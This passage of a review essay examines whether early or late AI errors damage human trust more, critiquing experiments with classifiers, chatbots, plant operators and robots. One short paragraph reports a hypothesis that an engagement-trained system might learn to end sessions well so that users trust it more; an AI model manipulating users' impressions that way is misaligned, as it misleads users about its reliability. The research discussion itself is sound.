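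However, the evidence that a late error lowers trust more than an early one is weak. Average trust was 3.01 after errors at the end and 3.11 after errors at the start. The p-values for comparisons between groups imply that ratings within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. That gives the 0.10-point gap a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to +0.3, so it could easily be due to chance.

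The gap might be larger for severe errors alone, but Freel and colleagues do not establish this. They report that the military group that saw a severe error last differed significantly from groups that saw a mild error or no error, but they list no significant difference between a severe error at the end and one at the start. Their overall analysis of timing also included the groups that saw no errors. Without those groups, timing was only just significant (p = 0.047) and its interaction with severity was not (p = 0.08).

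The averages for individual conditions are unreliable because the groups were small. In the social media setting, two groups saw no errors, yet their average trust differed by about 0.27 points, more than twice the overall gap between early and late errors.

In their written comments, participants reacted to an early error in different ways. One moderator wrote that the classifier had gone "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool" after its first answer. Another participant who saw the error first wrote that the later correct answers meant nothing, because the classifier could still make substantial mistakes. Freel and colleagues say that people in the military setting were less forgiving of severe early errors. These comments show how people explained their opinions afterwards, but they can't show how much the first answer influenced them.

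### The problem of when to ask

A classifier that errs on the last image has no later answers with which to regain trust, and Freel and colleagues acknowledge that late errors limit the opportunity for repair. Their final rating is therefore a poor way to compare the damage that early and late errors do.

Suppose someone rates their trust after each of 14 cases. The rating stays at 4 out of 5 until an error lowers it by a full point. Each correct answer then restores a quarter of whatever trust is still missing. The error does exactly the same immediate damage at any point in the session:

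| Position of the error | Rating just after the error | Rating after case 14 | Average of all 14 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3 | 3.00 | 3.96 | 3.72 |
| Case 12 | 3.00 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| Case 14 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.93 |

The latest error looks worst if researchers compare final trust ratings, but the earliest looks worst if they compare average ratings, because an early error leaves more cases in which trust is below its usual level. Researchers could therefore report either a recency effect or a primacy effect from the same people, depending on which measure they chose.

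The final rating can even be lower after a small drop than after a larger, earlier one. If the error on case 3 lowered the rating by two points instead of one, the person would still finish at 3.92, above the 3.44 that follows a one-point drop on case 12. An experimenter who asked only at the end would wrongly conclude that the late error had lowered the rating more.

A person who gives the low final rating really does trust the system less at that moment, and someone who has to decide immediately whether to buy it may well decline. But for someone who keeps using it, the difference would soon disappear. After ten more correct answers, the rating of someone who saw the error on case 14 would be 3.94.

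Freel and colleagues raise the related concern that if people judge a system by its latest outputs, a developer could inflate trust by arranging for sessions to end well, or a system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do so. They did not test this hypothesis but propose it for future work.

Recovery from early and late errors is also hard to compare because fewer cases remain after a late error. If researchers require trust to return to its earlier level, a slow recovery after a late error will look like no recovery. If they instead count trust as recovered once the drop is no longer statistically significant, having fewer cases makes the data noisier and a finding of recovery more likely. Late errors can therefore look more or less harmful depending on the criterion.

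A fairer experiment would follow early and late errors with the same number of correct answers and include a group that sees no errors. Comparing each group with the error-free group at the same point would separate the effect of an error from changes in trust that would have happened anyway. Researchers would also need to measure reliance case by case, because an average over the session hides the drop after an error and the recovery that follows. Asking people to rate their trust after every case is riskier, because the belief-adjustment model predicts that repeated questions lead people to give more weight to recent evidence.

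### What the experiments agree on

The timing of the measurement can explain much of the apparent conflict. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only after the last image, when people who had seen a late error had just seen it. The same explanation would apply to Mesters's result if participants filled in the trust scale at the end, but the conference abstract does not give the timing. Freel and colleagues also cite conflicting robot studies. In one, failures at the end damaged trust more, while in another, severe errors at the beginning did.

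The results for reliance are easier to reconcile, because no study found that people followed advice less after a late error than after an early one. Kim and colleagues found that early errors reduced reliance more than late ones, Kahr and colleagues found a significant reduction only after early errors, and Mesters found no difference. A late error can apparently lower people's reported trust in an AI without changing their behaviour much.

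Kim, Kahr, Freel and their colleagues all report evidence that good performance can repair the effects of an error. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reliance recovered after late errors but stayed lower after early ones. That persistent loss is the strongest evidence in this group of studies for a lasting first impression. In Kahr and colleagues' legal task, however, trust and reliance recovered even after early errors, and some of Freel and colleagues' participants described a similar recovery after a bad first answer.

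Control over the advice might explain why that loss persisted in Kim and colleagues' experiments but not in the legal task. In the legal task, Kahr and colleagues' participants evaluated each case themselves before and after seeing the advice, which may have given them the kind of control that made timing unimportant in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Mesters's participants could also revise their own estimates, and timing did not detectably affect how much they used the AI. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and errors, so only an experiment that varied both control and timing, with an equally large error in every group, could settle whether control explains the difference.

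In her 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, which includes the study of early and late errors, Kahr concludes that some initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. She also concludes that people become more tolerant of errors as they get to know a system, but warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. An experienced user can reasonably disregard a late error if it is isolated, but not if the system has started to get worse.

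## Experiments with language-model assistants

In most advice experiments, the algorithm gives a number or a verdict. An assistant such as ChatGPT replies in prose, can argue for its answer and handles many kinds of task, and most people have used one before they take part in an experiment. Three experimental papers from 2026 examine how evidence against such an assistant affects people's opinion of it. When people could see that the assistant was wrong, they lowered their opinion of it, but often by less than the evidence warranted. They kept following its answers when nobody told them it was wrong. None of the papers compares early errors with late ones, so they cannot show whether the first few answers get extra weight.

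### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. They first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and stated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool.

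Participants then chatted with the assistant about four of these questions, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer on all four questions, on two or on none. On a fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how many people switched to its side on that question.

| Experiment | People | Told the right answers? | After 4 right of 4 | After 2 right of 4 | After 0 right of 4 |
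|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | 106 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | 97 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Fourth | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

In the first experiment, participants who had just learned that the assistant was wrong four times in a row still sided with it 61% of the time. By the formula for the unbiased user, such an assistant is right about 17% of the time, so its advice on a two-option question is a reason to choose the other answer. These participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they followed it more than their ratings would suggest. However, the researchers had picked the question each person was least sure about, and calculated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance.

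The third experiment made it harder for the assistant to persuade people, because the last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). After four right answers, the assistant still talked 67% of people out of their correct answer. They may have been sensible to change their minds, since the assistant had been right every time so far and, across the experiments, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. After four wrong answers, the assistant persuaded 21% of people. Jones and colleagues point out that this was not significantly above the 3% or so expected by chance (p = 0.067), but that hardly shows that people had stopped listening to the assistant.

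Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, but participants could barely tell whether the assistant was right. The researchers had chosen two questions that each person had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, and so did one that was always wrong. To someone sure of all four of their own answers, both assistants would have looked right half the time. These participants were in much the same position as the novices who could not tell one insect from another, so the result does not show that a good opinion of the assistant survived four wrong answers.

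People did partly notice the errors, though. In the second experiment's first conversations, 88% of people accepted a true argument that contradicted their answer, and 54% accepted a false one. At the end, people who had talked to the always-wrong assistant also estimated that it made more errors, yet they followed it just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. If so, people can notice an early error without it leaving a lasting impression. But this analysis was exploratory, and the gap between true and false arguments in first conversations did not clearly reappear in the third experiment.

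The researchers varied how often the assistant was right but did not vary when its errors came. The errors could come early or late only for the group that heard two right and two wrong arguments. In the fourth experiment, that group had 77 people. If the order was random, about 13 of them would have heard both wrong arguments first, which is too few for a comparison.

### Whether trust starts high

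Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and then lose trust rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people switched to the model's answer in their first conversation, compared with 50% who switched to a human adviser's. After four right answers from the model, 90% switched to its answer, which was not a significant rise.

However, a starting level of 83% leaves little room for improvement. The comparison was also uneven because more of the arguments in the first conversations were true. An exploratory comparison that corrected for this showed a rise from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), so people probably did gain some trust from a good start.

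Switching to the assistant's answer in the first conversation doesn't measure trust alone, since a good argument can persuade someone who has no opinion of its source. In the third experiment, some participants saw only the assistant's answer, with no argument. Among those who received feedback, about 30% adopted the answer when it first contradicted theirs at the start of the session, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation. Much of the high initial rate of switching therefore seems to come from what the assistant wrote, not from its reputation. The comparison isn't perfect, because the instructions called the source of the bare answers "an experimental AI assistant", which may have lowered expectations.

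### Errors in fluent text

Written reasoning is harder to check than a box around a face, particularly when the flaw is an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged chains of reasoning that contained planted errors, and they noticed contradictions and invented facts more readily than omissions. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, they missed the flaw and relied heavily on the model, about twice the rate for contradictions (14.5%) or invented facts (13.0%). Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer.

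Knowing the subject may help less here than in the insect study. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability initially answered more questions correctly, but were no harder to persuade. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about how real experts would respond to bad arguments in their own field.

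*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compares ways of correcting a social chatbot's factual error. Corrections from the chatbot itself and from outside sources changed people's beliefs equally well, but only self-correction left the chatbot's credibility undamaged overall. Even after self-correction, some users' trust did not return to its earlier level. How a user learns of an early error may therefore affect the impression it leaves, which makes the effect of an error's timing harder to study in isolation.

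### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

An assistant may write well but plan badly, and users find it hard to predict which tasks it will fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined how people's beliefs about an AI change when they move from one task to another. In the experiment, 240 adults in the United States checked ten sentences for grammar, planned ten one-day trips and answered ten questions about pictures. For each item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures.

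Participants carried part of their opinion into the next task. If one person's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. Two people who finished the grammar task 40 points apart would therefore start the trip-planning task about 12 points apart, before either had seen a plan.

Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. Participants used the same assistant throughout, and a system that makes grammatical mistakes may well get train times wrong too. Some carry-over is reasonable if a system's abilities tend to be correlated, and participants had no way of knowing whether they were.

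Part of the link could also arise because some people give generous estimates of everything. The statistical model allowed for differences in each person's general level, but there is better evidence that experience mattered. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's starting estimate for the next. Once the model included people's own estimates from the end of the previous task, actual accuracy did not detectably improve the prediction, so people apparently carried over the impression they had formed.

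Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be unbiased). The researchers calculated the unbiased adjustment from how firmly each person held their starting opinion, which they measured by asking participants in advance what they would believe after one correct answer and after one error.

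Slow adjustment differs from primacy because it preserves the opinion that people bring to a task without giving extra weight to the first outputs they see. Someone who takes half of every Bayesian step ends up halfway between their starting belief and the unbiased conclusion. If they start at 70% and the evidence points to 40%, they finish at 55%, whatever order the answers came in. In one of the paper's own examples, a user who sees one invented fact keeps distrusting the assistant through many correct answers. Slow adjustment explains this poorly, because a slow updater would also have reacted weakly to the invented fact.

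Among people equally confident in their own ability, those whose estimate of the AI's ability was 10 points higher had about 21% higher odds of letting it answer an item. If the belief caused the choice, the 3 points that carry over would raise the odds by about 6%, a small effect on any single decision.

Participants did the tasks in one of six orders, so some began with the AI at its best and others with it at its worst. Biswas and colleagues adjust for task order in their analyses, but do not compare people's final opinions of the AI as a whole across orders. Errors also fell at random points within each task, and the main analyses do not separate early errors from late ones.

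### Paying for a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 adults in the United States watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results. To measure reliance, the researchers had them bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

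The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who cared only about expected earnings should bid the reward multiplied by the chance of success, which is about 42, 33 and 25 cents under the unbiased user's formula. Actual bids fell by 6 cents rather than 17, so participants responded to the failures only weakly, much like those in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill or disliked the gamble.

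The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because people find simple failures surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after simple failures and 25 cents after complex ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.161). People did expect AI to be less useful after simple failures than after complex ones (p = 0.036). Uneven performance may therefore lower people's opinion of AI without much changing what they will pay to use it.

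### Opinions formed before the experiment

Almost everyone now has expectations of a chatbot before first using it. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants' first estimates were 8.4 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

Such an opinion can be hard to shift for good reason. A user who has had 45 right answers out of 50 from similar assistants should put a new one's accuracy at about 88%, and four errors in a row from it should lower that only to 82%. A newcomer who sees the same four errors should estimate 17%. The experienced user's small adjustment is not a bias if the new assistant really is like the old ones. But an assistant that is usually right would rarely make four errors in a row, so the user should start to suspect that this one is different.

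In an exploratory analysis of participants' backgrounds, Anthis and colleagues found that those who rarely or never followed AI-related material bid about 9 cents less than the others after the assistant failed five times on simple diagrams. The researchers suggest that people with weaker expectations react more strongly to surprising errors. But the background question covered news, films and research papers about AI, not use of AI tools, so the result doesn't show that experienced users have firmer opinions.

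Experience could help people catch errors or make them complacent. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to find the right answer, while people with more chatbot literacy were more likely to find it. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. These are correlations, and they don't show where the trust came from.

Participants in experiments on first impressions may already have read many answers from similar assistants before they see the first one in the laboratory. Random assignment keeps this earlier experience from creating a false order effect, but the experience could easily hide a real one.

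### The missing test of order

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people who see a chatbot's errors early with people who see the same errors late. Pesenti and colleagues made that comparison, but with a system that draws boxes around faces.

Anthis and colleagues' data come closest to filling the gap. About half of their participants watched the tool work from the simplest diagram to the most complex, and the rest watched in reverse order, so failures on both simple and complex diagrams came early for some people and late for others. The researchers adjusted for the order but did not report a comparison of early and late failures. They have published the data, so others could make that comparison.

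With roughly 288 people in each group, that comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in bids of about 0.23 standard deviations. But the summary participants saw before bidding would probably weaken any order effect, because it reminded them how often the tool had failed overall. Participants also watched someone else's prompts and never talked to the tool themselves, so finding no order effect here would not rule one out for a chatbot.

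## Machine operators, robots and repeated sessions

Experiments with chatbots and image classifiers usually take place in one short sitting. Research on people who supervise machines goes back further, and some of its experiments last for hours or resume days later. Participants also have to act on the machine's output and deal with the results, but the samples are small and the machines are simple. The evidence is clear that a fault lowers trust and that trust recovers slowly, but much less clear on whether an early fault does more lasting damage than a late one.

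### Faults in a simulated plant

In a 1992 study, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with controllers that could work automatically or by hand, and tracked the operators' trust as faults occurred. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite the study as evidence that a single failure can considerably reduce an operator's trust, and say that the slow recovery of trust in their own experiment agrees with its results.

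Lee and Moray suggested that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automatic controllers against their confidence in their own skill. If so, the same early fault could lead a confident operator to switch to manual control while an unsure one keeps relying on the machine. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis reporting four experiments with a plant of this kind, found that a fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials. A rating taken straight after the fault could therefore miss part of the effect.

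In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, but trust otherwise changed little with experience. Operators took over from automation they distrusted. They used automation they trusted, and monitored it less the more they trusted it.

Operators' habits could make a first impression last. An operator who trusts a machine watches it less and is less likely to notice its faults. An operator who takes over by hand no longer sees how well the machine would have done, as in the hot-stove effect. But trust would also change little if the machine's performance changed little. The findings cover how a fault affects trust, but not whether its timing matters.

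Muir and Moray also reported that trust rests at first on faith in the machine, and only later on its dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. This failed replication doesn't cast doubt on the finding that faults lower trust. It may give early outputs a larger role, because people need to see a machine work before they can judge its dependability.

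### Missing the first failure

Operators often miss the first error after a faultless run, then lose a lot of trust when they discover it. Two experiments by Manzey and colleagues show both parts of this first-failure effect.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, such as a leaking valve, they had to identify the cause and order the right repair. For three of the five 40-minute blocks, 42 of the students had an automated aid that named the cause. They could check its diagnosis by opening gauge readings and graphs. The researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and to check it every time.

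The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students who worked without the aid misidentified the same fault.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some people had looked at the readings without taking them in.

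To test this, they stopped the simulation in the second experiment as soon as participants had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven of the 88 participants had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

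A good first impression might therefore survive even obvious errors if people have stopped looking for them. Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias does not cover this case, because in that model people misread ambiguous evidence. Here the readings clearly contradicted the aid, but some participants no longer paid enough attention to notice.

### Failing at the start as well as the end

The second experiment also tested whether an early failure makes people more careful. Each of the four groups had 22 engineering students, and every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. Two of the groups also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start.

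| First diagnosis | Correct diagnoses that followed | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 in total | 6 of 22 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Correct | 20 in total | 3 of 22 |
| Wrong | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 people who had seen no earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one (p < 0.03). The difference is based on only 11 errors, and an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05.

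Manzey and colleagues had expected a longer faultless run to make people more careless, but it had no significant effect. Among people who had seen no failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. An early failure also helped less in the longer sessions, where it reduced the number of people who accepted the wrong diagnosis by one instead of six. The benefit may fade with time, but the numbers are too small to tell.

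The two groups with longer sessions also rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 10, before each of the four blocks and at the end. In the group that saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks. In the other group, trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low at the end of the first block, although the aid had been right five times since. Trust then recovered over the next two blocks but never reached the first group's level. The ratings clearly changed differently over time in the two groups (F(4, 164) = 5.56).

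The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. The ratings can't establish that number, because the last rating before the second failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses, and the next came after the second failure had lowered trust again.

The remaining gap should not be treated as a primacy effect either. Until the end of the session, only one group had seen a failure, so their opinions should have differed. Under the formula for the unbiased user, the estimated accuracy is 94% after 15 correct diagnoses and 89% if there is also one failure, whenever it occurs.

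The late failure gives some evidence of the opposite effect. When the aid first failed after 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell to slightly below its level before the session. An unbiased user's estimate would have dropped only from 95% to 91%. Participants therefore seem to have given that one failure far too much weight, either because it was recent or because people weigh failures more heavily than successes. A rating taken several correct diagnoses later would help separate these explanations, but the session ended after the failure.

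An early failure had a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. People who had seen one checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among people who had not (F(1, 42) = 6.82, partial eta squared about 0.14). Manzey and colleagues found no sign that this difference shrank over the session, even as trust recovered.

Kahr and colleagues' legal task showed the reverse pattern after late errors, when stated trust fell but reliance did not. Greater care after an early failure could reflect a lasting first impression, but no group experienced a failure halfway through, which might have had the same effect.

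### Robots that become unreliable

Robot studies have come closer to testing the effect of timing. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people worked with a robot that had more than one mode of autonomy. The robot temporarily became less reliable at different points in different runs. These drops affected people's trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed.

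In a regression analysis, participants' trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This makes trust harder to model as a running score of the robot's successes and failures. Someone who steers badly after taking over from a faulty robot might trust it less, or might blame themselves and trust it more.

A year later, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied trust in real time in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. They noted that researchers usually ask about trust only after a run, which hides changes during the run and may produce answers that depend too much on its beginning or end. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) report in *Second chance for a first impression?* that, in this experiment, early unreliability affected trust more than later unreliability did.

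This result points towards primacy, but its meaning depends on how the researchers compared the runs. As in the advice experiments, an early drop lowers average trust over a whole run more than a late one does, even if the early drop leaves no lasting impression.

Other robot studies varied how much harm the errors did. In *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2017), participants followed an interactive storyboard in which a robot carried out ten tasks. Depending on the condition, the robot either did all ten correctly or did four correctly and made small or big errors in the other six. An emergency scenario at the end tested how far participants still trusted it. The study used responses from 154 people.

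Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2020) also tested a physical robot. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* describes an exploratory study with only six participants, who met a companion robot in a real house in six scenarios over three weeks. Across the storyboard and physical robot studies, the researchers observed that errors did more damage when they came at the beginning and had severe consequences.

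This also suggests primacy, even though testing at the end of the storyboard should, if anything, have increased the effect of late errors. By contrast, Freel and colleagues reported the lowest trust in an image classifier when a severe error came last. The evidence on robots is stronger for severity than for timing. The 2017 paper concludes that bigger errors reduce trust more. In the summary of her doctoral thesis, Rossi says she investigated both severity and timing, but the conclusion she gives is about severity.

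The three-week study adds realism because its participants dealt with a real machine in a home and had time to change their minds. But it had only six participants, so it adds little statistical evidence. Even if researchers split six people evenly between two conditions, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about three standard deviations. The study can show how trust might change over several weeks, but not how often it does.

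Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, varied how well a robot guided people in a navigation task and then measured their trust in a second round. A single failure significantly reduced trust. As in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, though, people who saw a failure had evidence that the machine was less reliable, so their lower trust need not be a bias.

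### Trust from one trial to the next

In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues tracked trust more closely by asking for a rating after every output. Their 21 participants inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory. A warning light indicated whether each glass was faulty, and participants chose to pass the glass or examine it. They then saw its true condition and rated their trust in the light from 1 to 7.

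Each participant did 30 trials with each of four versions of the light. The first was always right. The other three were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and came in random order. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest rating across all four versions became 0 and their highest became 1.

Failures changed trust more than successes did. One failure lowered it by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by only 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing. Yu and colleagues conclude that each further failure in a row lowers trust more than the one before. Their averages support this only for the third failure, since the second lowered trust by a further 0.15, slightly less than the first.

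A failure also reduced trust less late in the 30 trials than near the start. Yu and colleagues call this the inertia of trust, and compare it with Lee and Moray's observation that trust stays stable once formed. Trust in the imperfect versions settled after roughly 20 to 26 trials. Inertia is a bias only if people's opinions become resistant to change faster than an unbiased user's would.

The average ratings suggest that people learned the differences between the lights well. Over the last five trials, average trust in each version correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (r = 0.9996). But the correlation uses only four points, one for each version, and each point averages people who saw the failures in different orders. Someone who saw three failures early could have finished with much lower trust than someone who saw them late, and the correlation would not show it. Yu and colleagues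 do not compare such people, although the failures occurred at random and their data would allow it.

The experiment also can't show how a bad first version would have affected trust, because everyone began with a perfect light. That may have made the 70% version seem worse by contrast. Yu and colleagues suggest that the minimum accuracy needed to keep users' trust is somewhere between 70% and 80%, because average trust fell over time with the 70% version but not with the 80% one. People might have tolerated more errors if they hadn't used the perfect light first.

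Trust ratings and behaviour did not always change together. Yu and colleagues scored reliance by how consistently people based their choices on the light, whether they followed it or did the opposite. With the 90% version, trust and reliance were unrelated across all 30 trials (r = 0.06) but closely related from about trial 19 (r = 0.92). An early trust rating may therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour.

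Participants' opinions of the machine settled within about 25 trials, but learning was easy because the machine had only two possible outputs and participants found out the truth after every trial. A person using a system with many functions, or one whose mistakes stay hidden, could need much longer.

### Three sessions, two days apart

Tolmeijer and colleagues tested whether a first impression lasts through a break. In each of three sessions, two days apart, participants looked for a home for each of two people, with requirements such as a room under €300 with permission to register at the address. Only one of the 12 homes on the site met each person's requirements. Participants could search by hand or ask an intelligent system for a suggestion, which they could check before submitting. They earned £0.25 for each correct home.

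In each of the three sessions, the system was either always right or always wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to the eight possible sequences, such as a good session followed by two bad ones, or two bad sessions followed by a good one. Of the 203 people who completed all three sessions, the researchers excluded two for unreliable participation, which left 201, with 24 to 26 in each group. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire at the end of every session.

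Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. People who had only one good session trusted the system more on average if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). The order made no significant difference for people who had two good sessions.

These averages combine the ratings from all three sessions, so they have the same weakness as average trust in the insect study. The table shows what an unbiased user would estimate after each session, assuming they looked at both suggestions every time.

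| Good sessions | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 54% |
| Second only | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Third only | 25% | 17% | 37.5% | 26% |
| First and second | 75% | 83% | 62.5% | 74% |
| First and third | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Second and third | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 46% |

Someone with no bias would report average trust 28 points higher if their only good session came first than if it came last, yet would finish with the same opinion either way. The result that Tolmeijer and colleagues cite for first impressions could therefore occur without any bias. They also note that average trust did not differ significantly between people whose only good session came first and people whose second and third sessions were good, although the second group received twice as much correct advice. But even without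 bias, average trust would be slightly higher in the first group.

The null result for people with two good sessions is also hard to interpret. An unbiased user's average would vary with order just as much in those groups. The researchers excluded the trust scores of 26 people who never used the system, and the degrees of freedom in the main test imply that they analysed only about 154 people, or 19 per group. With groups that small, they could easily have missed a large difference, especially after correcting for 28 comparisons between groups.

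Participants' behaviour provides a fairer test. At the start of the third session, before the system had given any new advice, some people had experienced a good session followed by a bad one, and others a bad session followed by a good one. Combining the groups that shared the same first two sessions gives the following shares who asked for a suggestion on the first task of the third:

| First two sessions | People | Asked for a suggestion |
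|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 48 | 48% |
| Good, bad | 50 | 58% |
| Bad, good | 52 | 65% |
| Good, good | 51 | 75% |

People used the system more if it had served them better, but those who started with a good session did not use it more than those who started with a bad one. The difference was 7 percentage points in favour of a good second session. This is too uncertain to show a recency effect, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points in favour of a good start to 26 points in favour of a good second session. Individual groups also varied a lot by chance. Two groups had identical histories of two bad sessions at this point, yet 33% of one and 63% of the other asked for a suggestion.

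The experiment gives better evidence that trust can recover from a poor start. Among people whose first session was bad and whose next two were good, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted that it would not recover significantly. They suggest that people may forgive early mistakes if a system appears to be learning, but the study did not test this.

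Some people still accepted good advice after two bad sessions. In the group whose only good session was the last, 15 of 24 people asked for a suggestion on the first task of that session, and about 10 of those 15 submitted it. They could check the home's details first, so they didn't have to trust the system to benefit from its advice.

The paper reports no test of whether trust recovered completely. Such a test would compare trust after the third session between people who had the same number of good sessions in different orders. The researchers have made their data public, so others could run it. The study may make recovery look easier than it is in ordinary use, because participants were paid an extra £1 for returning, whereas people who choose their own tools may never come back after a bad first session.

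## What explanations do to an impression already formed

People can regain trust in a system by watching it work well, but that takes time, and some will have stopped using it by then. Explanations might work faster, but no published experiment since 2021 appears to have tested directly whether they undo a first impression. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that the usual local explanations do little to change an established opinion, although explanations of why a system fails may do more.

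### The missing test

A proper test would show some participants the system's successes first and others its failures first, and give explanations to half of each group. Everyone would then judge the same cases, some of which the system got right and some wrong, so that researchers could measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

Such a test needs many people. If order shifts judgements by half a standard deviation when nobody sees explanations, researchers would need about 130 people in two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that shift. For the same chance of detecting that explanations remove the shift completely, they would need about 500 people in four groups, or about 2,000 if explanations only halve it.

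The timing of explanations also matters. In the 2021 kitchen-video experiment, which found no significant interaction but could easily have missed one, participants who got explanations had them from the start. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations keep an impression from forming. To test whether explanations undo an existing impression, researchers would have to withhold them until participants had formed one.

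Other studies contain only part of this design. In their insect study, Nourani and colleagues varied the order of errors but showed everyone explanations. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) comes closer, describing an exercise in which people challenge an AI's advice and explanations. It proposes that the order of accurate and inaccurate advice affects how appropriately people rely on the AI. But the exercise includes explanations, so comparing the two orders cannot show whether order would have mattered more without them.

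### How informative an explanation has to be

Explanations can leave a first impression almost intact even if people read them carefully and without bias. Suppose two users are judging the same new output. One had a good start with the system and thinks the output has an 80% chance of being right. The other had a bad start and puts the chance at 30%. Both then see an explanation that looks convincing. By Bayes' rule, each should update their odds like this:

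new odds = old odds × (chance of a convincing explanation if the output is right / chance of one if it is wrong)

The table shows what they should conclude from two kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | After a good start | After a bad start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Convincing for 90% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones | 86% | 39% | 47 points |
| Convincing for 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones | 97% | 79% | 18 points |

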